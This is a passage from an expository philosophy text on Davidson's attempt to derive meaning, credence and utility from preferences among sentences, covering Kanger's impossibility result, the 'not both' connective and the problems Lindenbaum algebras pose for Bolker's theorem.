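In an unpublished lecture in Oslo in the autumn of 1979, Davidson tried the exclusive "or", which makes a compound that is true when exactly one of its parts is true. This is somewhat connected to Ramsey's method, because the gamble "A if C, B if not C" resembles "either C and A, or not-C and B", although Rabinowicz notes that this paraphrase leaves out the link between the event and the prize.

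Success would have been only partial, because the exclusive "or" can't define every other connective. It can't define "not", for example, because joining false sentences with the exclusive "or" always produces another false sentence, and "not" has to turn a false sentence into a true one.

Under Davidson's new test, if Anna prefers *p* to *q*, then *p* ∘ *q* must rank no higher than *p* and no lower than *q*. The Swedish logician Stig Kanger was at the meeting because its host, the philosopher Dagfinn Føllesdal, thought he could help with the formal side of Davidson's project. Kanger showed Davidson that exclusive "or" does not generally pass this test if preferences follow expected utility.

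Rabinowicz gives a counterexample with three equally likely cases. Exactly one of Carl, Dora and Eva will visit Anna, and their visits have utilities 0, 2 and 3, respectively. Let A be "Carl or Dora will come" and B be "Carl or Eva will come".

| Sentence | True if the visitor is | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| A | Carl or Dora | 1 |
| B | Carl or Eva | 1.5 |
| A or B, but not both | Dora or Eva | 2.5 |
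| not A | Eva | 3 |
| not B | Dora | 2 |

The exclusive disjunction ranks above both A and B because it rules out Carl, the least welcome visitor, whom A and B both allow.

The test works if A and B are incompatible, since averaging then puts the disjunction between them. Davidson may have overlooked this restriction. But the interpreter can't apply the restriction until he knows which sentences are incompatible. Even if he could, the test wouldn't distinguish "either ... or, but not both" from the ordinary "or", because the two are equivalent for incompatible sentences.

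The original test also accepts expressions it should reject. "Ben will come whether or not it rains" is true exactly when Ben comes, so it ranks equally with "Ben will come". If ∘ meant "whether or not", *p* ∘ *q* would always rank equally with *p*, so it would always pass the test.

### Kanger's impossibility result

Kanger developed his objection into a two-page note, published in Uppsala in March 1980, which doesn't mention Davidson. It concerns two conditions that he said "seem evident":

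- **Interpolation.** If A ranks above B, their exclusive disjunction ranks no higher than A and no lower than B.
- **Four levels.** There are some A and B such that A, B, "not A" and "not B" all rank at different levels.

He proved that no ranking can meet both. He checked all twenty-four possible orders of the four items, assuming that the agent can compare any two. Rabinowicz gives a shorter proof that needs only transitivity. Let X be the exclusive disjunction of A and B, and suppose that A ranks above B.

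1. By interpolation, X ranks no higher than A and no lower than B.
2. If X isn't level with A, then A ranks above X, and interpolation also applies to A and X. Their exclusive disjunction is B, so B ranks no lower than X. Together with step 1, this makes B level with X.
3. So X is level with either A or B. The same reasoning applies if B ranks above A.
4. X is also the exclusive disjunction of "not A" and "not B", because exactly one of two sentences is true when exactly one of them is false. So X is level with either "not A" or "not B".
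5. One of A and B is therefore level with one of "not A" and "not B", and there are not four levels.

In the visitors example, A, B and their negations have utilities 1, 1.5, 3 and 2. These are four levels, so interpolation had to fail.

Rabinowicz explains the appeal of both conditions by showing that each fits a plausible way of ranking sentences. Expected utility allows four levels but not interpolation. Interpolation holds if Anna judges every sentence by a single representative case, such as the best case where it is true, the worst, or the one most like the actual world. If she goes by the best case, A is worth 2 because Dora might come, and B is worth 3 because Eva might. Their exclusive disjunction is also worth 3, the same as B. But "not A" is worth 3 and "not B" is worth 2, which leaves only two levels.

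Kanger's result rules out Davidson's second test for any agent whose preferences follow expected utility and are as varied as Anna's. It does not show that preferences are paradoxical.

### "Not both"

Davidson presented his third proposal in Uppsala in the spring of 1980, with Kanger as his host, at the Hägerström lectures, an annual series by a visiting philosopher. *Donald Davidson i Uppsala* (Rabinowicz and Österberg 1980) gives that year's title as "Toward a Unified Theory of Meaning and Action". Davidson kept to the third proposal in his later work, and it replaced the first test in the revised version of his 1980 essay. In *Jedinstvena teorija mišljenja, značenja i djelovanja*, a translation of the revised version, he thanks Kanger for showing why an earlier attempt would not work and for improving the new one.

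This time Jeffrey used a principle that does follow from averaging. A sentence and its negation are incompatible, and their disjunction is a tautology. If Anna prefers one to the other, the tautology ranks strictly between them, and if she is indifferent, all three rank equally. Jeffrey calls a sentence good if it ranks above a tautology and bad if it ranks below, so a sentence and its negation can't both be good or both be bad. In Anna's ranking of tomorrow's weather, for instance, "dry" (utility 1) and "no downpour" (0.44) are good, while their negations, "rain" (−1) and "downpour" (−1.75), are bad.

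Unlike the principle behind the first test, this one doesn't depend on how likely the sentences are. But to use it, the interpreter needs a negation and a tautology. If ∘ means "not both", he can build them from ∘ alone. *p* ∘ *p* means "not *p*", and *q* ∘ (*q* ∘ *q*) means "not both *q* and not *q*", which is a tautology. Davidson used a slightly longer tautology, which Rabinowicz simplifies. With Rabinowicz's addition, there are three conditions:

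- **Opposite sides.** For all *p* and *q*, if Anna ranks *p* above *q* ∘ (*q* ∘ *q*), she ranks *p* ∘ *p* level with it or below it. If she ranks *p* below *q* ∘ (*q* ∘ *q*), she ranks *p* ∘ *p* level with it or above it.
- **Variation.** For some *p* and *q*, she is not indifferent between *p* ∘ *p* and *q* ∘ *q*.
- **Comparability.** For some *p* and *q*, she ranks *p* level with *q* ∘ (*q* ∘ *q*) or above it.

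Davidson began with opposite sides and added variation in 1990. Rabinowicz added comparability.

### Sixteen possible meanings

The two parts of a compound sentence can be true or false in four combinations, and the compound can be true or false in each. So ∘ could express any of 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 truth functions. For each function, the table shows what the two compounds would mean and which condition rules that meaning out.

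| Meaning of *p* ∘ *q* | *p* ∘ *p* | *q* ∘ (*q* ∘ *q*) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* and *q* | *p* | *q* | violates opposite sides |
| *p* or *q* | *p* | *q* | violates opposite sides |
| *p*, whether or not *q* | *p* | *q* | violates opposite sides |
| *q*, whether or not *p* | *p* | *q* | violates opposite sides |
| *p*, or not *q* | tautology | *q* | violates opposite sides |
| both or neither | tautology | *q* | violates opposite sides |
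| exactly one | contradiction | *q* | violates opposite sides |
| *p* but not *q* | contradiction | *q* | violates opposite sides |
| not *q*, whether or not *p* | not *p* | *q* | violates opposite sides |
| not *p*, whether or not *q* | not *p* | not *q* | violates opposite sides |
| *q*, or not *p* | tautology | tautology | violates variation |
| always true | tautology | tautology | violates variation |
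| neither | not *p* | contradiction | violates comparability |
| *q* but not *p* | contradiction | contradiction | violates comparability |
| always false | contradiction | contradiction | violates comparability |
| **not both** | not *p* | tautology | meets all three |

If ∘ meant "and", for example, the opposite-sides condition would require that whenever Anna ranks *p* above *q*, she also ranks *p* level with *q* or below it. A single strict preference rules this out. If ∘ meant "exactly one", she would have to rank a contradiction, which has no place in Jeffrey's ranking. If ∘ meant material implication ("*q*, or not *p*"), the condition would be met trivially, because both compounds would be tautologies, and tautologies are always level with each other.

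Rabinowicz shows that opposite sides and variation are not enough, contrary to Davidson's claim, because "neither" and "always false" also meet both conditions. "*q* but not *p*" is a third exception. In all three cases *q* ∘ (*q* ∘ *q*) is a contradiction, so Anna ranks nothing above or below it, and the opposite-sides condition never applies.

Whether Rabinowicz's extra condition is needed depends on what the interpreter records when he shows Anna a contradiction. If she always takes the other card, he may record the contradiction as her least preferred sentence. "Neither" then violates opposite sides, because for almost every *p*, Anna ranks both *p* and "not *p*" above the contradiction. The other two exceptions violate variation, because all contradictions are tied at the bottom. Davidson's two conditions would then suffice. But under averaging a contradiction has no place in the ranking,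 so the interpreter would have to delete these entries before calculating credences.

### From "not both" to the other connectives

If ∘ means "not both", the definitions of the other connectives are short:

- "not *p*" is *p* ∘ *p*.
- "*p* and *q*" is (*p* ∘ *q*) ∘ (*p* ∘ *q*).
- "*p* or *q*" is (*p* ∘ *p*) ∘ (*q* ∘ *q*).

The interpreter can then look for Anna's everyday words. Here Davidson relies on the condition that logically equivalent sentences rank equally. If adding some word to a sentence *p* always produces a sentence that ranks equally with *p* ∘ *p*, the interpreter can conclude that the word means "not". The connective ∘ needn't be a single word, since any regular way of making one sentence out of two will do. English has only the phrase "not both".

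Negation also gives him a way to compare credences that doesn't involve disjunctions. Suppose that Anna ranks two good sentences level with each other. If their negations are also level, the two sentences are equally likely. If one negation is worse, the corresponding sentence is more likely, as with the draw and the job. With the tautology at 0, Davidson obtains a credence from two utilities, which comes to

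P(*p*) = 1 / (1 − U(*p*) / U(not *p*)).

If Anna's utilities are 1 for a dry day and −1 for rain, her credence in a dry day is ½. Utilities of ⅔ and −2 fit the same ranking, but give her a credence of ¾. Finding the connectives therefore does not reduce the indeterminacy that Bolker's uniqueness theorem allows.

### "It is improbable that both"

The sixteen rows cover only truth functions. Rabinowicz objects that Davidson never considered that ∘ might not be truth-functional. It might mean "it is impossible that both" or "it is improbable that both".

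Suppose Anna thinks the chance that Ben will visit is either 0.8 or 0.2, and finds the two equally credible. A visit has utility 1 and no visit has utility −1. If ∘ means "it is improbable that both", then "Ben will come" ∘ "Ben will come" amounts to "It is improbable that Ben will come". This is true if the chance is 0.2, so its utility is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6. "Ben will not come" has utility −1. Both sentences are bad, which is all that the opposite sides condition requires.

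The supposed tautology also ranks as it should. With *q* as "Ben will come", *q* ∘ (*q* ∘ *q*) means "It is improbable that Ben will come and that his coming is improbable". If the chance that he comes is 0.8, his coming isn't improbable, so the conjunction is false. If the chance is 0.2, the conjunction is true only if he comes, which is improbable. The whole sentence is therefore true in both cases and ranks level with a tautology.

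Some unusual sentences would expose the mistake. "Ben will come, or his coming is improbable" is mildly good, with a utility of about 0.11, because it excludes only the case in which he is likely to come but doesn't. The sentence has at least a 0.8 chance of being true on either hypothesis. Anna is therefore certain that the sentence isn't improbable, and she can't rank the claim that it is. This violates the opposite-sides condition, but an interpreter who doesn't understand her sentences would find the violation only by luck. The condition covers infinitely many sentences, and he can test only some of them.

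### Which comes first, the constraints or the connectives?

Rabinowicz also finds the procedure circular. Opposite sides is a reliable guide to "not both" only if Anna's preferences obey averaging, which the interpreter can't check until he has found the connectives. He has no guarantee in advance that she ranks sentences by expected utility rather than, for example, by their best cases.

His reply to both objections is that the interpreter can provisionally take ∘ to mean "not both" and check whether Anna's preferences then meet all the Bolker-Jeffrey constraints. If they do, the interpreter keeps the hypothesis; otherwise he tries another connective, and eventually another kind of evidence. This fits Davidson's general view of how people apply a theory, although Rabinowicz is surprised that Davidson never discussed the two objections in his essays.

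The reply handles "improbable" well. If *p* ∘ *p* means "not *p*", applying the construction twice should give a sentence that Anna ranks equally with *p*. But "It is improbable that it is improbable that Ben will come" is true only if the chance of a visit is 0.8, so its utility is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. "Ben will come" has utility 1, so Anna ranks the two sentences differently.

It also considers what happens if Anna judges each sentence by its best case. "Not both" still meets the three conditions, because if a sentence excludes the best possible case, its negation includes that case, so she ranks the negation level with the tautology. The interpreter therefore identifies the connective correctly even though his assumption about her preferences is false. He discovers the error when he checks averaging, because she ranks "Eva will come" above "Dora will come" but ranks "Dora or Eva will come"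 level with "Eva will come" instead of strictly between the two.

If the interpreter has mistakenly recorded which sentences Anna finds more likely instead of which she prefers, a possibility that Hattiangadi and Stefánsson also raise, he can notice the mistake before he checks averaging. The ranking then has a tautology at the top and a contradiction at the bottom, and none of the sixteen truth functions meets all three conditions. "Not both" fails because a sentence with credence ½ and its negation both rank below the tautology.

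In these cases a false assumption at the start leads to a visible failure later, so the circle looks harmless. But they don't prove that every wrong hypothesis would fail. Rabinowicz presents the reply as a standard way to test a theory as a whole, and doesn't show that only one assignment of meanings to the connectives could pass the test.

### Adding the sentences she holds true

The interpreter could identify the connectives more directly if he also knew which sentences Anna holds true and which she holds false. Rabinowicz states three conditions under which ∘ means "not both":

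1. Whenever she holds *p* or *q* false, she holds *p* ∘ *q* true.
2. Whenever she holds *p* ∘ *q* true, she doesn't hold both *p* and *q* true.
3. She holds *p* ∘ *q* false if, and only if, she holds both *p* and *q* true.

These conditions exclude connectives that aren't truth-functional. If Anna thinks Ben has a 60% chance of coming, she holds "It is improbable that Ben will come" false without holding "Ben will come" true, which violates condition 3. She can also hold "Ben will come" false without thinking it impossible that he will, so the connective "it is impossible that both" violates condition 1.

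Condition 3 faces the earlier problem that someone may hold several sentences true but not their conjunction. Suppose Anna holds a sentence true when her credence in it is at least 0.8 and false when it is at most 0.2. She may then hold *p* and *q* true without holding "not both" false, so even the right connective can violate the condition.

The interpreter can avoid this by weakening condition 3, so that the agent holds *p* ∘ *q* false *only if* she holds both *p* and *q* true. "Not both" meets the weaker condition on this account of holding true, because a conjunction is never more likely than either of its parts. It is also the only truth function that meets both conditions 1 and 2. The weaker condition still excludes "improbable", and condition 1 still excludes "impossible". The interpreter can then use the additional evidence without first settling exactly how holding true relates to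 credence, provided that holding true requires a fairly high credence.

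## 1978 to today: can a language supply enough sentences?

Once the interpreter has found Anna's words for "not", "and" and "or", he can look for her credences and utilities. For this stage Davidson relied on Bolker's existence theorem, which requires a Boolean algebra that is atomless and complete. Rabinowicz argues that the sentences of a language never form such an algebra, and concludes that Davidson's project is "doomed from the start".

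### Grouping sentences into an algebra

Rabinowicz turns sentences into a Boolean algebra by grouping those that are equivalent because of their connectives alone. These groups form the *Lindenbaum algebra* of the language. To negate a group, one adds "not" to any sentence in it and finds the group that contains the result. "And" and "or" work the same way. Anna must be indifferent between equivalent sentences, so each group has a single place in her ranking.

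The size of the algebra depends on the number of atomic sentences, which are sentences not built from others with truth-functional connectives. Two atomic sentences give 16 groups, one for each truth function of the two. Three give 256, and four give 65,536.

A finite algebra is always complete, but it has atoms. If *p* and *q* are the only atomic sentences, "*p* and *q*" determines the truth value of every sentence in the language, so no consistent sentence is stronger.

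A language with infinitely many atomic sentences has no atoms. Any consistent sentence A contains only finitely many atomic sentences, so some atomic sentence *q* doesn't occur in it. "A and *q*" is consistent, because A places no restriction on *q*. It is also stronger than A, because A can be true while *q* is false.

### Why some disjunctions are missing

An infinite Lindenbaum algebra is not complete, however, because it has too few sentences to express every infinite disjunction. The proof has five steps.

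1. Every sentence is a finite string of letters, so one can put all the sentences in a numbered list, shortest first. The atomic sentences have a list of their own: *s*₁, *s*₂, *s*₃ and so on.
2. Let *e*₁ be *s*₁, let *e*₂ be "not *s*₁, but *s*₂", let *e*₃ be "neither *s*₁ nor *s*₂, but *s*₃", and so on. Each of these sentences is consistent, and any two of them are exclusive.
3. Suppose the algebra were complete. Then for every set of numbers, finite or infinite, it would contain the disjunction of the matching *e* sentences. This disjunction is the strongest item that all of them imply.
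4. Different sets would have different disjunctions. Suppose 5 is in set K but not in set L. Then *e*₅ implies the disjunction for K. But every *e* sentence for L implies "not *e*₅", so the disjunction for L implies "not *e*₅" too. If the two disjunctions were the same, *e*₅ would imply its own negation.
5. There are more sets of numbers than sentences. Given any numbered list of sets, one can describe a set that isn't on it, namely the set that contains each number *n* exactly when the *n*th set does not. So some of the disjunctions are missing.

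Grouping the sentences differently would not help. English can express some infinite disjunctions with words such as "some", as in "the bridge will open at some time", but all English sentences can still be put in one numbered list. The same argument applies to any infinite Boolean algebra, because it contains infinitely many mutually exclusive elements.

Rabinowicz gives a different proof, which he credits to the Swedish logician Sten Lindström, but it contains a slip. He assumes that a complete algebra would have to contain a *consistent* sentence for the conjunction of all the atomic sentences. Completeness requires only that the algebra contain the weakest item that implies every atomic sentence. No consistent sentence implies them all, so that item is the contradiction, which the algebra does contain. The theorem is still true, as the five steps show.

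Bolker's existence theorem therefore doesn't apply to the sentences of any language. Rabinowicz notes that Piers Rawling had already suggested in a 1996 draft that these requirements might be a problem for Davidson. Davidson never discussed the issue.

### What a small vocabulary leaves open

Suppose Anna's language had only one atomic sentence, *p*, and she preferred *p* to "not *p*". By averaging, the tautology ranks between them, and this ranking is all there is to her preferences. Any credence *c* in *p* strictly between 0 and 1 fits it. If the tautology has utility 0, *p* can have utility 1 − *c* and "not *p*" utility −*c*, since their average weighted by credence is *c* × (1 − *c*) − (1 − *c*) × *c* = 0. An interpreter who knew all of Anna's preferences could tell that she wasn't certain either way about *p*, but not how likely she thought it was.

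Adding a few more sentences may not help. In the earlier ranking of tomorrow's weather, suppose Anna's credences are 0.1 in a dry day, 0.1 in drizzle and 0.8 in a downpour, instead of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and her utilities for the three are 100, 5 and 0.

| Tomorrow | New utility |
|---|---|
| dry | 100 |
| no downpour | 52.5 |
| dry or a downpour | 11.1 |
| rain or no rain | 10.5 |
| drizzle | 5 |
| rain | 0.6 |
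| downpour | 0 |

The order is the same as before, although Anna now thinks a downpour four times as likely. *Any* credences above zero in the three kinds of weather fit this ranking. If a dry day has utility 1 and a downpour 0, it is enough to give drizzle a utility slightly below the credence in a dry day divided by the sum of the credences in a dry day and in a downpour.

This is more indeterminacy than Bolker's uniqueness theorem allows. His transformations could raise the credence in a downpour from 0.2 to almost 0.55, but not to 0.8. Rabinowicz, following Jeffrey, says that the uniqueness part of the theorem doesn't need an atomless and complete algebra. That can't be right for finite algebras, and Fishburn notes that Bolker's strong uniqueness results don't apply to them.

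### Sentences that Anna thinks impossible

Grouping sentences by their connectives alone causes a further problem, which Rabinowicz doesn't raise but which follows from his construction together with averaging. "This wall is red all over" and "This wall is green all over" are two atomic sentences, so their connectives don't make their conjunction inconsistent. The conjunction therefore has a place in the Lindenbaum algebra, although Anna is certain that it is false.

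Call this conjunction Z. Under averaging, Anna's ranking cannot include an item with zero credence, so Bolker left such items out of the algebra.

An interpreter can find these items from preferences and connectives, without knowing what they mean. He takes two sentences that exclude Z, one of which Anna prefers to the other, and joins Z to each with "or". If neither sentence moves in her ranking, her credence in Z is zero, because Z can't rank level with both and any credence in it would move at least one of them.

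According to Fishburn, Jeffrey keeps such items in his 1978 version of the theory and calls them null. Two items that differ only by a null item rank equally, and null items rank equally with the tautology by convention.

Once the interpreter has set the null sentences aside, the algebra may no longer be atomless. Suppose the atomic sentences are "Ticket 1 will win", "Ticket 2 will win" and so on without end, and Anna is certain that only one ticket can win. "Ticket 1 and ticket 2 will both win" is then null, so "Ticket 1 will win and ticket 2 will not" is equivalent for her to "Ticket 1 will win", which has become an atom. The interpreter needs other sentences, perhaps about the weather or the toss of a coin, that divide this possibility further.

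Anna still has views about some sentences to which she gives zero credence. The philosopher James Joyce (1999), in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, discusses people who are certain what they will do. Suppose Anna has irrevocably decided to spend the afternoon in the library. She gives zero credence to going to the cinema or to the dentist, so Jeffrey's theory can't represent her preference for the cinema. Joyce proposes using conditional probabilities that are defined even when the condition has zero probability. The interpreter then needs to know what Anna prefers, and what she finds likely, supposing that some sentence is true. He can still record these attitudes to sentences without knowing what the sentences mean, but it is harder to see how he would detect them.

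### Conditions for a finite algebra

One way to deal with the shortage of sentences is to replace Bolker's theorem with one for finite algebras. *Axiomatization of Jeffrey utilities* (Domotor, 1978) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for credences and utilities to exist in the finite case.

Bolker's four conditions are not sufficient there. Suppose Ben will come by train (T), come by bus (B), stay away but call (C), or stay away and not call (N). Anna doesn't care how he comes or, if he stays away, whether he calls. Write TC for "T or C", and so on. She might rank the fifteen possibilities as follows, from best to worst:

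T, B and TB (level) > TBC > TBN > TC > BC > TBCN > BN > TN > BCN > TCN > C, N and CN (level).

This ranking is transitive and satisfies averaging. It also satisfies continuity, which concerns only infinite series, and impartiality, which applies only when two disjunctions such as TC and BC are ranked equally, which never happens here. Yet no credences fit the ranking, because Anna must think the train more likely than the bus to rank TC above BC, but must think the opposite to rank BN above TN.

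This couldn't happen in Bolker's richer algebra. The interpreter could find some part of T, such as "Ben will come by train and sit by the window", that Anna ranked level with B and that tied with B when he joined each to C. By impartiality, the two would also tie when he joined each to N. Because the whole of T is just as good as this part and more likely, TN would rank above BN.

Domotor excludes all such patterns with a condition called *projectivity*. Fishburn explains it in terms of credences and utilities. Take any *n* sets of four sentences, A₁, B₁, C₁ and D₁ up to Aₙ, Bₙ, Cₙ and Dₙ, and suppose that the *n* products

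P(Aᵢ) × P(Bᵢ) × P(Cᵢ) × P(Dᵢ) × [U(Bᵢ) − U(Aᵢ)] × [U(Dᵢ) − U(Cᵢ)]

add up to 0. Suppose also that each B ranks at least as high as its A, and each D at least as high as its C, except perhaps in the last set. Then Dₙ can't rank above Cₙ, provided that Bₙ ranks strictly above Aₙ. Otherwise the last product would be positive and none of the others negative, so the sum couldn't be 0. An axiom about preferences can't mention these numbers, so it has to concern combinations of sentences for which the sum is 0 whatever the numbers are.

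The condition uses only Anna's ranking and the connectives, so it is as free of propositional content as Bolker's conditions. But it is much less convincing as a requirement of rationality. Most people can see why a disjunction should rank between its parts, while Fishburn finds that projectivity has little intuitive appeal, although it clarifies the mathematics. The interpreter must also know the whole ranking, which has 65,535 items for four atomic sentences. Even then, he may have as wide a choice of credences as in the weather example.

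*Axiomatization of Jeffrey utilities* also covers infinite algebras, which need not be complete. Its credences are additive over finitely many exclusive items, and the numbers come from an extension of the real numbers that includes infinitesimals, which are greater than 0 but smaller than every positive fraction. This result fits the Lindenbaum algebra better than Bolker's theorem does. However, Anna's credence in a sentence may then be infinitesimal, and no finite set of her preferences could distinguish that from a very small ordinary credence.

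### Adding comparative belief

Another repair adds comparative beliefs, which are judgments about which of two things is more likely. Konek notes that many Bayesians, including Savage and Joyce, treat these judgments as central to explaining what credence is.

Joyce was responding partly to critics of Jeffrey's theory. As he reports in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, they objected that even a rich system of preferences doesn't yield unique credences and utilities. In *Evidential Decision Theory*, an earlier chapter of his 1999 book, he proved an extension of Bolker's theorem that starts with two rankings, one by preference and one by likelihood. If each ranking meets its own conditions and the two fit together, the credences are unique, and only the zero and unit of the utilities remain arbitrary.

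A condition called *coherence* connects the rankings. Suppose Anna's preferences about Ben's visit imply, by the earlier test, that the train is more likely than the bus. Coherence then requires her to judge the train more likely. If she judges the bus more likely, no credences and utilities fit both her beliefs and her preferences.

Comparative beliefs can settle what preferences leave open. In Bolker's theory, Anna's credence in a dry day could be 0.5 on one assignment and 0.75 on another. If she considers a dry day exactly as likely as rain, the credence must be 0.5, and only one assignment in the family fits. A single comparative belief can therefore be enough, provided that her preferences have already ruled out every assignment outside that family.

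An interpreter can record that Anna is more confident of one sentence than of another without knowing what either means, so the evidence is still free of propositional content. But he needs some way to detect comparative confidence and distinguish it from preference before he can ask her which attitude she is expressing.

Joyce wouldn't regard it as a loss that the interpreter no longer infers belief from preference alone. He thinks that reducing the laws of rational belief to those of rational desire is a mistake, and that the attempt forces theorists to impose overly strong structural conditions on preferences. The loss would be more serious for Davidson, because he wanted to derive credences from preferences.

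Even if likelihood judgments over a rich enough algebra determine Anna's credences, her preferences may still reveal something about the strength of her beliefs that her comparative beliefs leave out. An undated paper, *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence*, derives a unique probability function from a preference ranking and a confidence ranking together. Under certain conditions, that function contains more meaningful information than the confidence ranking does.

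### Extending the ranking to a richer algebra

Comparative belief narrows the choice of credences but doesn't add any sentences to the language. Joyce's theorem still requires an atomless algebra and assumes the agent can compare any two items. Joyce defends both as *extendibility* requirements. A rational person needn't have all these attitudes, but it must be possible to extend the ones she has to a ranking that meets the conditions.

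Joyce doesn't accept this defense for every demanding condition. Fishburn's 1973 theory of conditional preference implies that some act could make a person indifferent between an asteroid destroying all life within five minutes and a thousand years of peace and happiness. Joyce replies that no such act exists, so it makes no sense to ask someone to extend her preferences to it. Adding finer distinctions to Anna's ranking is a much more modest request. She could start thinking about a coin toss and rank "It will drizzle and the coin will land heads" without changing any of her present preferences.

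A finite ranking, though, can be extended to one that meets Bolker's conditions exactly when some credences and utilities fit it. If such numbers exist, one can add an endless series of tosses of a coin that Anna considers fair and doesn't care about, dividing each possibility into ever smaller parts with the same utility. Adding the infinite combinations of tosses, and ignoring differences that have zero credence, then gives a ranking that meets the conditions. Conversely, if Anna's ranking is part of one that meets the conditions, Bolker's theorem supplies numbers for the larger ranking, and they fit the smaller one too. The interpreter therefore can't use extendibility as an independent reason to think the numbers exist.

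Perhaps he could let the language determine the extension by adding only the conjunctions and disjunctions that the Lindenbaum algebra lacks. In the smallest such completion, some consistent sentence implies each consistent new item. But this algebra is of no use for Bolker's theorem, which delivers credences that add up even over infinitely many mutually exclusive items.

To see why, take the numbered list of all consistent sentences. For each *n*, choose a consistent sentence *d*ₙ that implies the *n*th sentence on the list and has a credence of at most 1/2ⁿ⁺¹. Such a sentence always exists, because any consistent sentence can be divided into as many mutually exclusive parts as one likes, and with enough parts, at least one must have a credence that low. Let D be the disjunction of all the *d* sentences. Its credence is at most ¼ + ⅛ + … = ½.

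But D is also the tautology. If "not D" were consistent, some consistent sentence, say the seventh on the list, would imply it. Since *d*₇ implies the seventh sentence, it would then imply "not D" as well as D, which is impossible because *d*₇ is consistent. So D must have credence 1, but its credence can't exceed ½. Therefore no such credences exist on this completion, and no preferences on it except complete indifference can meet all of Bolker's conditions.

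A workable extension has to treat certain infinite combinations as impossible, and which ones depends on what Anna believes. One example is the claim that, in the long run, half of the atomic sentences on the list are true. If she regards the sentences as independent, her credence in this claim is 1 if she gives each sentence a credence of one half, and 0 if she gives each a credence of one third. An interpreter who chose an algebra in which the claim was certain would already have made an assumption about her credences.

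He can construct the extra items from uninterpreted sentences, so he doesn't need to know what any sentence means. But he can't observe preferences between infinite combinations, so the extension gives him no new evidence. Different extensions may also give different credences to Anna's actual sentences. In the case of the single sentence *p*, for any number between 0 and 1, there is an extension that gives *p* that credence.

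### Accepting a range of credences

The interpreter could instead do without Bolker's theorem. At any time he has only a finite list of Anna's preferences, and he can look directly for credences and utilities that fit it. If he finds some, he doesn't need a theorem to prove that they exist. If several assignments fit, he can keep them all and attribute to Anna only what they have in common.

Rabinowicz considers the reply that approximate credences might be good enough for Davidson, since Davidson accepted that interpretation leaves some things indeterminate. Rabinowicz answers that someone would have to prove that Bolker's theorem holds approximately for a rich enough algebra of sentences, and that such a proof is far from trivial.

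In a favorable case, approximation can work as follows. Suppose Anna's credences are 0.35 that Ben will come by train, 0.25 that he will come by bus and 0.4 that he won't come. From her preferences among these possibilities alone, the interpreter can tell that she thinks the train more likely than the bus, but not how much more likely. Now suppose her language also contains a sentence *h*, which in fact means that a certain coin will land heads. The interpreter finds that Anna ranks "train and *h*" and "train and not *h*" equally and that they pass the test for equal credence, so each has half the credence of "train".

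He can compare one of these halves with "bus" in the same way, by joining each to "Ben won't come". "Bus" turns out to be more likely than half of "train". With more sentences like *h*, he can divide "train" into quarters, eighths and smaller parts.

| Sentences like *h* | Credence in the bus, as a share of the credence in the train |
|---|---|
| 0 | less than 1 |
| 1 | between 0.5 and 1 |
| 2 | between 0.5 and 0.75 |
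| 3 | between 0.625 and 0.75 |
| 10 | within a range of about 0.001 |

The true share is about 0.714. The interpreter does not need to know that *h* is about a coin, since he finds suitable sentences by their place in the ranking. But Anna's language must contain such sentences, and he must be able to recognise ties. The Stanford experimenters could only establish that a tie lay somewhere between two amounts of money.

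The method shows that an incomplete algebra can yield quite precise information, so "doomed from the start" is too strong. But it is not the general theorem that Rabinowicz asks for. It measures the ratio between credences in sentences that Anna ranks equally, and comparisons between different levels of her ranking still leave at least the indeterminacy that Bolker's uniqueness theorem describes. Davidson also loses the guarantee that any agent who meets a few simple conditions has credences and utilities. The interpreter has to find out case by case whether any credences and utilities fit the agent's preferences, and how narrow their range is.

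## 1974 to today: from numbers on sentences to beliefs and values

Once the interpreter has worked out Anna's credence and utility for each of her sentences, he still has to find out what they mean. Davidson has him begin with the visible events that change her credences.

### Finding out what the sentences are about

The easiest sentences to interpret are those Quine called observation sentences, such as the one Anna believes whenever the coffee is ready. The interpreter can provisionally assume that this sentence is true exactly when the coffee is ready.

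The interpreter can't go through the whole language this way, because it has infinitely many sentences. Davidson therefore wants him to build a theory of truth like the ones the logician Alfred Tarski devised for formal languages. Such a theory has a finite number of rules for words and for ways of combining them, and from these one can derive the conditions under which each sentence is true. The rules also make guesses easier to test. If the interpreter decides that a word in the coffee sentence means "ready", it should normally mean "ready" in Anna's sentence about the tea too, and her credence in that sentence should depend on the tea.

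Logical patterns help the interpreter divide sentences into words. In Davidson's example, someone who assents to "John is taller than Sam" also assents to "Sam is shorter than John", and likewise for any other pair of names. The interpreter can conclude that "shorter than" reverses "taller than" before he knows that either concerns height. He can find the expression for identity similarly. If Anna is sure of "The mayor is my neighbour" and "The mayor plays the drums", she should also be sure of "My neighbour plays the drums". Davidson sets aside intensional phrases such as "Anna wants to meet", for which this inference fails.

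Other sentences have no accompanying visible event, so the interpreter needs conditional credences. Suppose Anna's credence is 0.4 in the sentence about a patter on the roof, 0.3 in the one about rain and 0.24 in their conjunction. Her credence in rain *given* the patter is 0.24 / 0.4 = 0.6, twice her credence in rain alone. The interpreter can calculate this before he understands either sentence, because he already knows her word for "and". For a word like "infection", he would need many such figures. He might learn from them that a fever and a swelling each make Anna more confident of a sentence containing the word, and that a recovery within the hour makes her less confident.

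Davidson expects conditional credences to explain mistakes too. Suppose one dark morning Anna becomes confident of the coffee sentence when only tea is ready. The sentence may mean that the coffee is ready, in which case she is mistaken, or it may mean that there is a hot drink in the pot. If tasting tea would sharply lower her credence in the sentence, she has made a mistake.

This stage relies on an assumption about how Anna changes her mind. The simplest is *conditionalization*: when she learns that one sentence is true, her new credence in any other sentence equals her old credence in it given the first. Davidson conceded that his theory is static, with no rules for taking in new information, but he thought work by Jeffrey and Levi might supply them.

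### Charity in use

Several readings may still fit, and the interpreter then has to choose the one that makes Anna most reasonable. As a rough guide, Davidson suggests that agreement about general laws usually matters more than agreement about particular cases, and agreement about what anyone can see matters more than agreement about what is hidden. The interpreter should also preserve a connection between evidence and conclusion if the meaning of a word depends on it.

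Suppose Anna applies an unknown word to herring, cod and whales, and is sure that everything it applies to has gills. If the word means "fish", she is right about gills but wrong about whales, and if it means "sea animal", she is right about whales but wrong about gills. The guideline about laws favours "fish", whereas counting only her errors about particular animals favours "sea animal".

Davidson doubts that anyone can make these guidelines fully precise. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson repeat Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek's worry that three interpreters with different beliefs and desires would charitably interpret the same person in three different ways.

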